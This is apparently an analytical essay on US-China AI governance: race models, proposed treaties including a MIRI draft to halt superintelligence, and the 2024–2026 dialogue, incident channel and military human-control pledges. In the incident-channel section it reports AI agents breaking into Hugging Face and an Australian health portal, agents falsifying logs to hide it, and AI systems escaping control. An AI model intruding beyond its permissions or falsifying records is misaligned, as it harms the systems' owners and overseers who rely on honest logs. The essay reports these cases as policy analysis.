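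Under this design, the United States would tell China that an American company was about to release the research system, listen to any objections and then decide for itself. China would have to acquiesce unless the agreement gave it a veto.

Two such projects might slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can race, pause or choose any speed in between. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and if the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do best by waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria, and each company's choice depends on what it expects of the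 other.

Both companies do better by pacing, which means slowing AI development to match safety research, if the annual risk of disaster from racing is greater than the annual profit growth they would give up. Suppose racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development. Pacing would reduce that growth to 5% a year, so both companies would prefer to pace if racing carried more than a 5% annual risk of disaster.

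Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a company can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another reason for an agreement to cover internal models as well as public releases. However, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how far apart the rivals' capabilities turn out to be.

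Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But in their model, a rival's progress only reduces a company's profits. A government that feared permanent subordination would have a stronger motive to race.

### An American-led project and a nuclear-style regime

Belfield proposes institutions that could begin without China. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help to spread AI's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that broke those standards. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are this advanced, and they go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them for long.

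The national regulator, not the agency, would decide whether to release the research system, using the shared standards. If the regulator ignored those standards, other countries could cut off the country's supply of new chips. But the system would already be running on old chips, so the threat would work better against the country's next system than against this one.

Belfield concedes that the chip agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since some states would decide what others may have. It could also encourage smuggling and antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already deny China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

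Belfield also describes an American-led project with allied governments and leading companies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. By about 2030, a single training run may require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which allies could help pay. He compares this project with one run by a company and one run by the American government alone. In his judgement, the allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and avoiding misuse, second for security and last for feasibility.

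Allies would probably have no formal vote on the research system. Washington would consult them and then decide, though they could object or withdraw. Some would have leverage because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

China would have no say in the project, so it would need other reasons to acquiesce. Belfield argues that an American president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies were involved. The project would also have to produce risk assessments and test results for its members, and could show edited versions to Beijing. These are reasonable grounds for China to worry less about a surprise attack, but weaker grounds for it to trust the members' intentions. Belfield counts the project's "clear lead" over China as an advantage, but a rival that combined American laboratories with most of the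 world's advanced chip industry might frighten Beijing more than the United States would alone.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

A November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI that is safe.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acted only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, monitor training and classify research. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval at the data centre from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

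Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

The treaty would also ban research that made training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a legal training run five years from now could match one that needs 243 times as much computing today.

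The draft assumes very little trust. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both Washington and Beijing, and each would keep using its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

The treaty would treat the research system differently depending on when the company trained it. If the training run began after the treaty took effect and exceeded the limit, the company would need an exemption that either power could veto. If the company had already trained the system, it could probably keep running it. Scher and colleagues focus on training because controls on use would be more intrusive, but they warn that an AI able to automate much of AI development would require controls on both. Models have improved greatly since they wrote, so a treaty signed now might leave in use some systems they had hoped to prevent.

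### The trust a halt would still need

The treaty would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, but the Council would have to approve each one by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections of their own sites. The drafters borrowed the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

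The Council would also need consensus to find that a member had cheated, so the treaty would ultimately rely on force. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage or bomb it without the Council's permission, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. This would write something like MAIM into a treaty. China would have to accept in advance that the United States might attack its data centres, and trust Washington not to exaggerate the evidence. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but under the current draft the attacker could block a finding against itself.

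The draft does not set conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some, including years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the system, but leave the details "open to debate". The treaty would have no expiry date and only the Council could amend it, so the United States and China could each keep the halt in force.

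This double veto would reduce the risk of restarting too early. Suppose each government independently had a 10% chance each year of wrongly deciding that it was safe to restart. If either could end the halt alone, the chance of a premature restart within ten years would be about 88%. If both had to make the mistake in the same year, it would be about 10%. In practice, the two governments would read much of the same research, so they might make the same mistakes and the risk could be higher.

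But each government could also withhold its consent to gain something unrelated to safety. If American researchers solved alignment first, China might refuse to end the halt until it received concessions on trade or Taiwan. A government that expected to lose the race after the halt could claim that it was reluctant for safety reasons. Each government would also have to trust the other not to prepare for that race in secret, since inspectors could easily miss a small team working on new ideas.

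A government that lost patience could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine either government doing this, or anyone forcing it to. The two governments would need less trust in each other's promises about training than they would under an agreement that inspectors could not check, but they would need a good deal of trust in each other's judgement of what was safe.

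### Sharing discoveries so that the laggard stays out

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, look for a bargain that neither side would gain by breaking. In their model, two states each decide in every period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which brings the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss.

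Under the bargain, the lagging state does no research. Whenever the leading state discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, the sharing ends for good and they go back to competing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because the laggard uses only technology that the leader has already tested.

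When ordinary discoveries bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes even if the leader shares nothing. When the benefits are somewhat larger, the laggard would race without a bargain no matter how far behind it was, and the bargain may work only if the lead is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

In one of their examples, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard thinks its chance of winning is good enough to keep racing. With a lead of three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing. A discovery earns the leader 0.9 per period while nobody else has it, and 0.45 after the leader shares it. Withholding one discovery is therefore worth 0.45 per period for ever, or about 8.6 in total if each period counts 95% as much as the one before.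 For a leader that is certain to win, the benefits of keeping the laggard out of the race, such as fewer accidents, are worth less than that. A leader that might lose has another reason to share, because the difference between winning and losing is worth 5 per period for ever.

When Stafford and Trager reduce that difference from 5 to 2, the leader never shares. Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier, because a leader will give up more to avoid a race it could lose. In the assurance game, higher stakes raised the trust threshold instead.

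Governments would struggle to measure how far the leader is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the leader could halt while staying ahead. A follower that moves faster than the leader once did could close a seven-month gap on the first measure in much less than seven months. Neither measure shows how many important discoveries separate the leader from the follower.

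### When sharing works without verification

In some cases, the leader can secure an agreement only by sharing, not by paying the laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and rejects the offer. Under a sharing bargain, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word and means the laggard can rely on that incentive instead of trust.

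Stafford and Trager also test the bargain when one side cannot monitor the other. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would expose it and it cannot openly use what it finds. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or damaging, because the laggard then stands to lose more by cheating than its chance of winning is worth.

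In the other version, the laggard cannot tell when the leader has discovered something, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can work if discoveries come at a moderate pace, bring moderate benefits, and are each unlikely to be the transformative one. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating. Neither version removes monitoring from both sides at once.

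These conditions suit a long race better than a short one. If AI is about to speed up its own development, a laggard could gain far more from a secret project. The model also gives the laggard no way to sabotage or attack the leader, and it ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader would release the research system at home and give its rival an older version if the system were an ordinary discovery, but would keep it if it were the transformative one, and the laggard would have to accept the result. The bargain could prevent a race but would not solve the commitment problem after deployment.

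The paper is a preliminary draft, and no later version seems to have appeared. Its basic idea could still guide smaller steps, such as sharing safety methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that sharing them would signal a wish to avoid a race, and that other states would probably adopt a good solution to alignment. As a precedent, it cites the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would make accidents less likely, but it would be weak evidence of good intentions, because a state that hoped to dominate its rival would also want the rival to avoid accidents.

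### Two powers or many

Two governments can agree more easily than many. If each member of a council has an independent 80% chance of accepting a proposal, two members will both accept it 64% of the time, and ten will all accept it 11% of the time. This is a good reason to keep the deciding group small, especially if the rules have to change as quickly as AI does.

A small group of countries could also achieve a lot. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, another country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In an essay on states outside the treaty, MIRI argues that a partial coalition is enough to begin with, because the United States, China and their close allies could together stop almost anyone else from making advanced chips, and outsiders' existing chips would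 gradually wear out.

Under MIRI's proposal, new members would get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips and might be unable to sell AI services to members. If they tried to build superintelligence, they could face sanctions and eventually sabotage. The founders would bear the heaviest early costs of monitoring, which small countries could not easily afford.

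However, those small countries would have almost no say. Under the draft treaty, members outside the Council could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the Council could change the treaty without their votes. These members could leave only by giving up their large chip clusters. Allies in Belfield's project would have little formal power either, but they could withdraw much more easily. International law is another obstacle, because a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted them. The draft justifies attacks on outsiders as self-defence, but many lawyers would reject that unless the danger was imminent.

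Weaker states won more in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Stafford and Trager recount that other countries objected to a permanent division between those with nuclear weapons and those without. The superpowers then added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology, partly because several of the objectors could have built a bomb within about a decade. Scholars disagree about whether the United States meant to trade technology for restraint, and some research suggests that civilian help made weapons programmes more likely. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

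The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have leverage over AI because they can withhold chips or the equipment to make them, but most states have little to offer except their cooperation. Letting universities everywhere use the research system would give those states a reason to help enforce the treaty. If Washington and Beijing released it only to their own companies, other governments would have a reason to hide chips or recruit researchers whose work the treaty had banned.

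A coalition could start small and give other members more say over time. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and states took more than a decade to agree on its model for wider inspections. An AI agreement could let a few states set technical limits at first and promise the others a vote on permitted uses by a fixed date.

States able to wreck the deployment, such as Russia, would have to accept the agreement from the start. Russia has few advanced chips to lose, so threatening it with a chip ban would do little to make it acquiesce. The founders would need to offer it attractive terms instead.

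## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The United States and China have agreed to far less than any of these designs would require. Since 2023 they have held a few talks, endorsed human control over nuclear decisions and promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this limits which AI systems either country may build or release.

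### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, and the two sides authorised talks for the following year.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Both governments called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Talks open window for cooperation*), but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times it was a disappointment. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The two sides may have wanted different things from the start. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the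 dialogue mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington sent national security officials to discuss risk.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said later that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion is reasonable for a country that is behind, because a freeze would keep it behind.

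In Lima that November, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

The statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but not the advice behind it. A president who launched missiles because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would still have made the decision. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command systems, so neither can check whether the other complies. But a government would gain little by letting a machine start a nuclear war, so the statement could easily last without checks, as the Indian and Pakistani lists have. For the same reason, a state planning to exploit its rival would have endorsed the statement just as readily, so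 the endorsement is weak evidence of trust.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest, and there was no second round.

### The decision to resume talks

Both governments changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and he and Xi agreed to open a dialogue.

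The two governments described this decision differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a security measure, saying the governments would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry presented it as a partnership between equals, speaking only of a dialogue between "two leading AI powers" that would promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

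The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, notes that Bessent ranked the planned AI talks among the meeting's three most important achievements. But just before the visit, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave formal talks on AI governance "almost no support".

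### The September agreement

On September 20, Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The United States proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Deutsche Welle. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*), but on September 26 both governments published lists of what they had settled.

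*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese statements, which nearly match on AI. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese text still used the term AI.

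They also seem to count their meetings differently. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session had taken place during the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the American administration planned "inaugural talks" in November. The White House's own phrase, "next exchange", fits the Chinese count better.

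He and Bessent run the dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. The dialogue therefore has two senior leaders who meet often, but quarrels over tariffs could disrupt it. At the same summit, the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months.

A near miss may have contributed to the agreement. Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), retells a CNN report, published two days before the New York talks, that an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces gathered to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the incident. Neither government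 has linked it to the new channel.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Nothing published since then appears to settle either point.

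In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analysts suggest which incidents might trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gets into websites or networks in either country without permission. Agents have already done this elsewhere. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly be told of anything involving nuclear command systems.

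The reporting threshold matters because minor incidents are common. The British research group CLTR recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu. If the two governments reported all of them, a serious warning could get lost. But if each government sets its own threshold, it can withhold any incident that embarrasses it. Huxiu describes the threshold as the main unresolved disagreement and says Beijing wants to prevent Washington from deciding alone what counts as a serious threat to national security.

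A working channel could prevent a dangerous misreading. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside their power grid and think there is a 40% chance that Washington sent it. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents and a false one after 30% of deliberate intrusions. If a warning arrives, the officials should lower their estimate from 40% to 18%. If none arrives, they should raise it to 82%.

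The channel would therefore make Beijing more suspicious when Washington sent no warning, which is dangerous if Washington didn't know about the accident. If companies told the government about only half of their accidents, it could warn Beijing about only 45% of them, and the lack of a warning should then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack to only 46%. Chinese officials who overestimated how many accidents American companies report would mistake many accidents for attacks. Triolo therefore thinks both countries first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the alerts.

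The cargo ship case suggests a harder problem, because reporting it would have required Washington to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake and that its analysts were relying on a chatbot. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government may also expect its rival to use an honest admission against it.

### The round due in November

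On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next session for November 27.

By December 5 neither government appeared to have announced that this session had taken place. They may have met quietly or postponed the meeting. The silence is a little surprising, because China's Commerce Ministry publicised the September session within days. When a new US-China working group on agriculture met in Beijing in late November, the Chinese side promptly described the talks as candid and constructive, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*.

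### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, at the summit that also produced the three-way nuclear declaration. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He described the agreement in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

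These rules are quite different. The first would forbid a ship's defensive guns from firing automatically at incoming missiles. The third would let an officer approve an operation in the morning and leave drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, Washington has not explained whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole.

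The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, it says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. This is Xi's proposal rather than a joint commitment, and it does not mention weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the understanding Bessent described. The two presidents may well have agreed on it in conversation, but there is no public text that either government could accuse the other of breaking.

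Even a precise text would be very hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Governments would also have more reason to break this promise than the one about nuclear weapons, because a force that does not wait for human approval can act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. According to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*, the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Of the agreements compared earlier that states could not check, only the Biological Weapons Convention combined a large gain from cheating with almost no way for other states to see it.

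Human involvement may also be less effective than it seems. People took part at every stage of the operation against the Chinese cargo ship, so it would have satisfied all three of Bessent's rules. A person did stop the operation, but only at the last moment. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

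Trump's other remarks that week would have made it hard for Chinese officials to judge how far Washington would accept limits on AI. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they were.

### Chips, copied models and rival blocs

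Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips and restricted Chinese companies from renting them in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury was running the AI dialogue with China while helping to restrict China's access to computing power.

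Export controls are weak evidence of how the United States would use a lead in AI, because a cautious American government and a domineering one would both want to keep it. But the controls may widen that lead, which would increase what China could lose by trusting the United States.

American officials also have complaints. They suspect Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's outputs to acquire some of its abilities cheaply. The suspicion grew after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came surprisingly close to the best American ones. Bessent suggested sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

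After Shenzhen, Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for "any" attack that used AI. This was an overstatement, given what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face and the Australian health portal. Beijing could cite those cases as reasons to fear American models.

Each country is also gathering partners. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries in November, when a Chinese spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive groups (China News Service, 2026). China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which some people in Washington see as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership.

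China nevertheless came to the New York talks 12 days after the distillation accusations. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had ruled out discussing chip controls there, according to Huxiu. In Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese side had turned the conversation to chip controls. China now talks about AI risk without first settling the dispute over chips, which is modest evidence that it takes the risk more seriously.

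### Whether to cooperate despite distrust

Xiao Qian (2026), a deputy director of CISS, accepts in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that dialogue will not end the strategic competition between the United States and China. But Xiao argues that the dangers of the most advanced models cross borders, so the two countries need to manage them together, build confidence on technical matters and keep their rivalry from causing a crisis. Xiao also sees some convergence between AI developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have all begun to talk publicly about preparing for human-level AI.

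The Trump administration thinks that safety depends more on staying ahead. Bessent argues that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent's argument is a good one for hacking, since better models find and repair weaknesses sooner, but it is much less convincing for accidents with American models, which a bigger lead does nothing to prevent.

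Trump also complained that China wants "to stop our progress because we're leading", which mirrors the Chinese suspicion that Sullivan described. Each government thinks the other proposes limits to hold it back, and neither view is unreasonable. A country that is behind would like its rival to slow down whether or not its own intentions are good, so asking for restraint is weaker evidence of good intentions than offering to restrain itself.

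Trump put the American lead at a year or more, above the estimate of about seven months mentioned earlier. Chan thinks this confidence makes the president more willing to permit talks, but considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results in September might be near the most the relationship could support, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks a dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

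These forecasts are plausible for the next year or two, but they depend on both governments continuing to see AI mainly as a prize. Washington's attitude to talks changed within weeks when Mythos appeared.

### Technical work that rivals could share

Scientists might be able to do more than diplomats for now. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research the United States and China could do together without advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving one side an opportunity to harm the other. They conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols is the most suitable.

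Verification is a sensible subject for cooperation. A device that fingerprints the data leaving a data centre does not make anyone's models more capable, and each government would trust it more if its own engineers had helped design it. Shih and colleagues' paper shows that Chinese and Western researchers can already work together on verification.

Bessent's planned exchange on testing would need more care. The two sides could safely compare general procedures, such as how long to test a model and who signs off on its release. Detailed tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon are riskier to share, because the questions and correct answers may be useful to a weapons programme. Sharing test results would also show a rival where a model is weakest.

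### Confidence-building and declarations

| Commitment | Public text | What the other side could observe | Closest Cold War parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Matching statements | Nothing | A declaration of principle |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Matching statements | Whether meetings happen and who attends | The technical talks of 1958 |
| Incident channel (2026) | Matching statements, with no definition of an incident | Whether messages arrive, and how promptly | The 1963 hotline |
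| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | None | Nothing | A declaration of principle, but unwritten |

The incident channel comes closest to Cold War confidence-building, because each government could see for itself whether the other was using it. The two countries also agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to China's foreign ministry. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that this emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

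But so far the United States and China have only promised to set up the channel. Ten weeks after the September summit, neither government has publicly named an office to answer an AI alert. The 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened ten weeks after the signing. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also defined what they would report to each other, including any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

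The United States and China could do the same with little more trust than they have now. They could name the two offices, exchange test messages every month, and list a few cases that always require a warning, such as an AI agent found inside the other country's power grid or hospitals.
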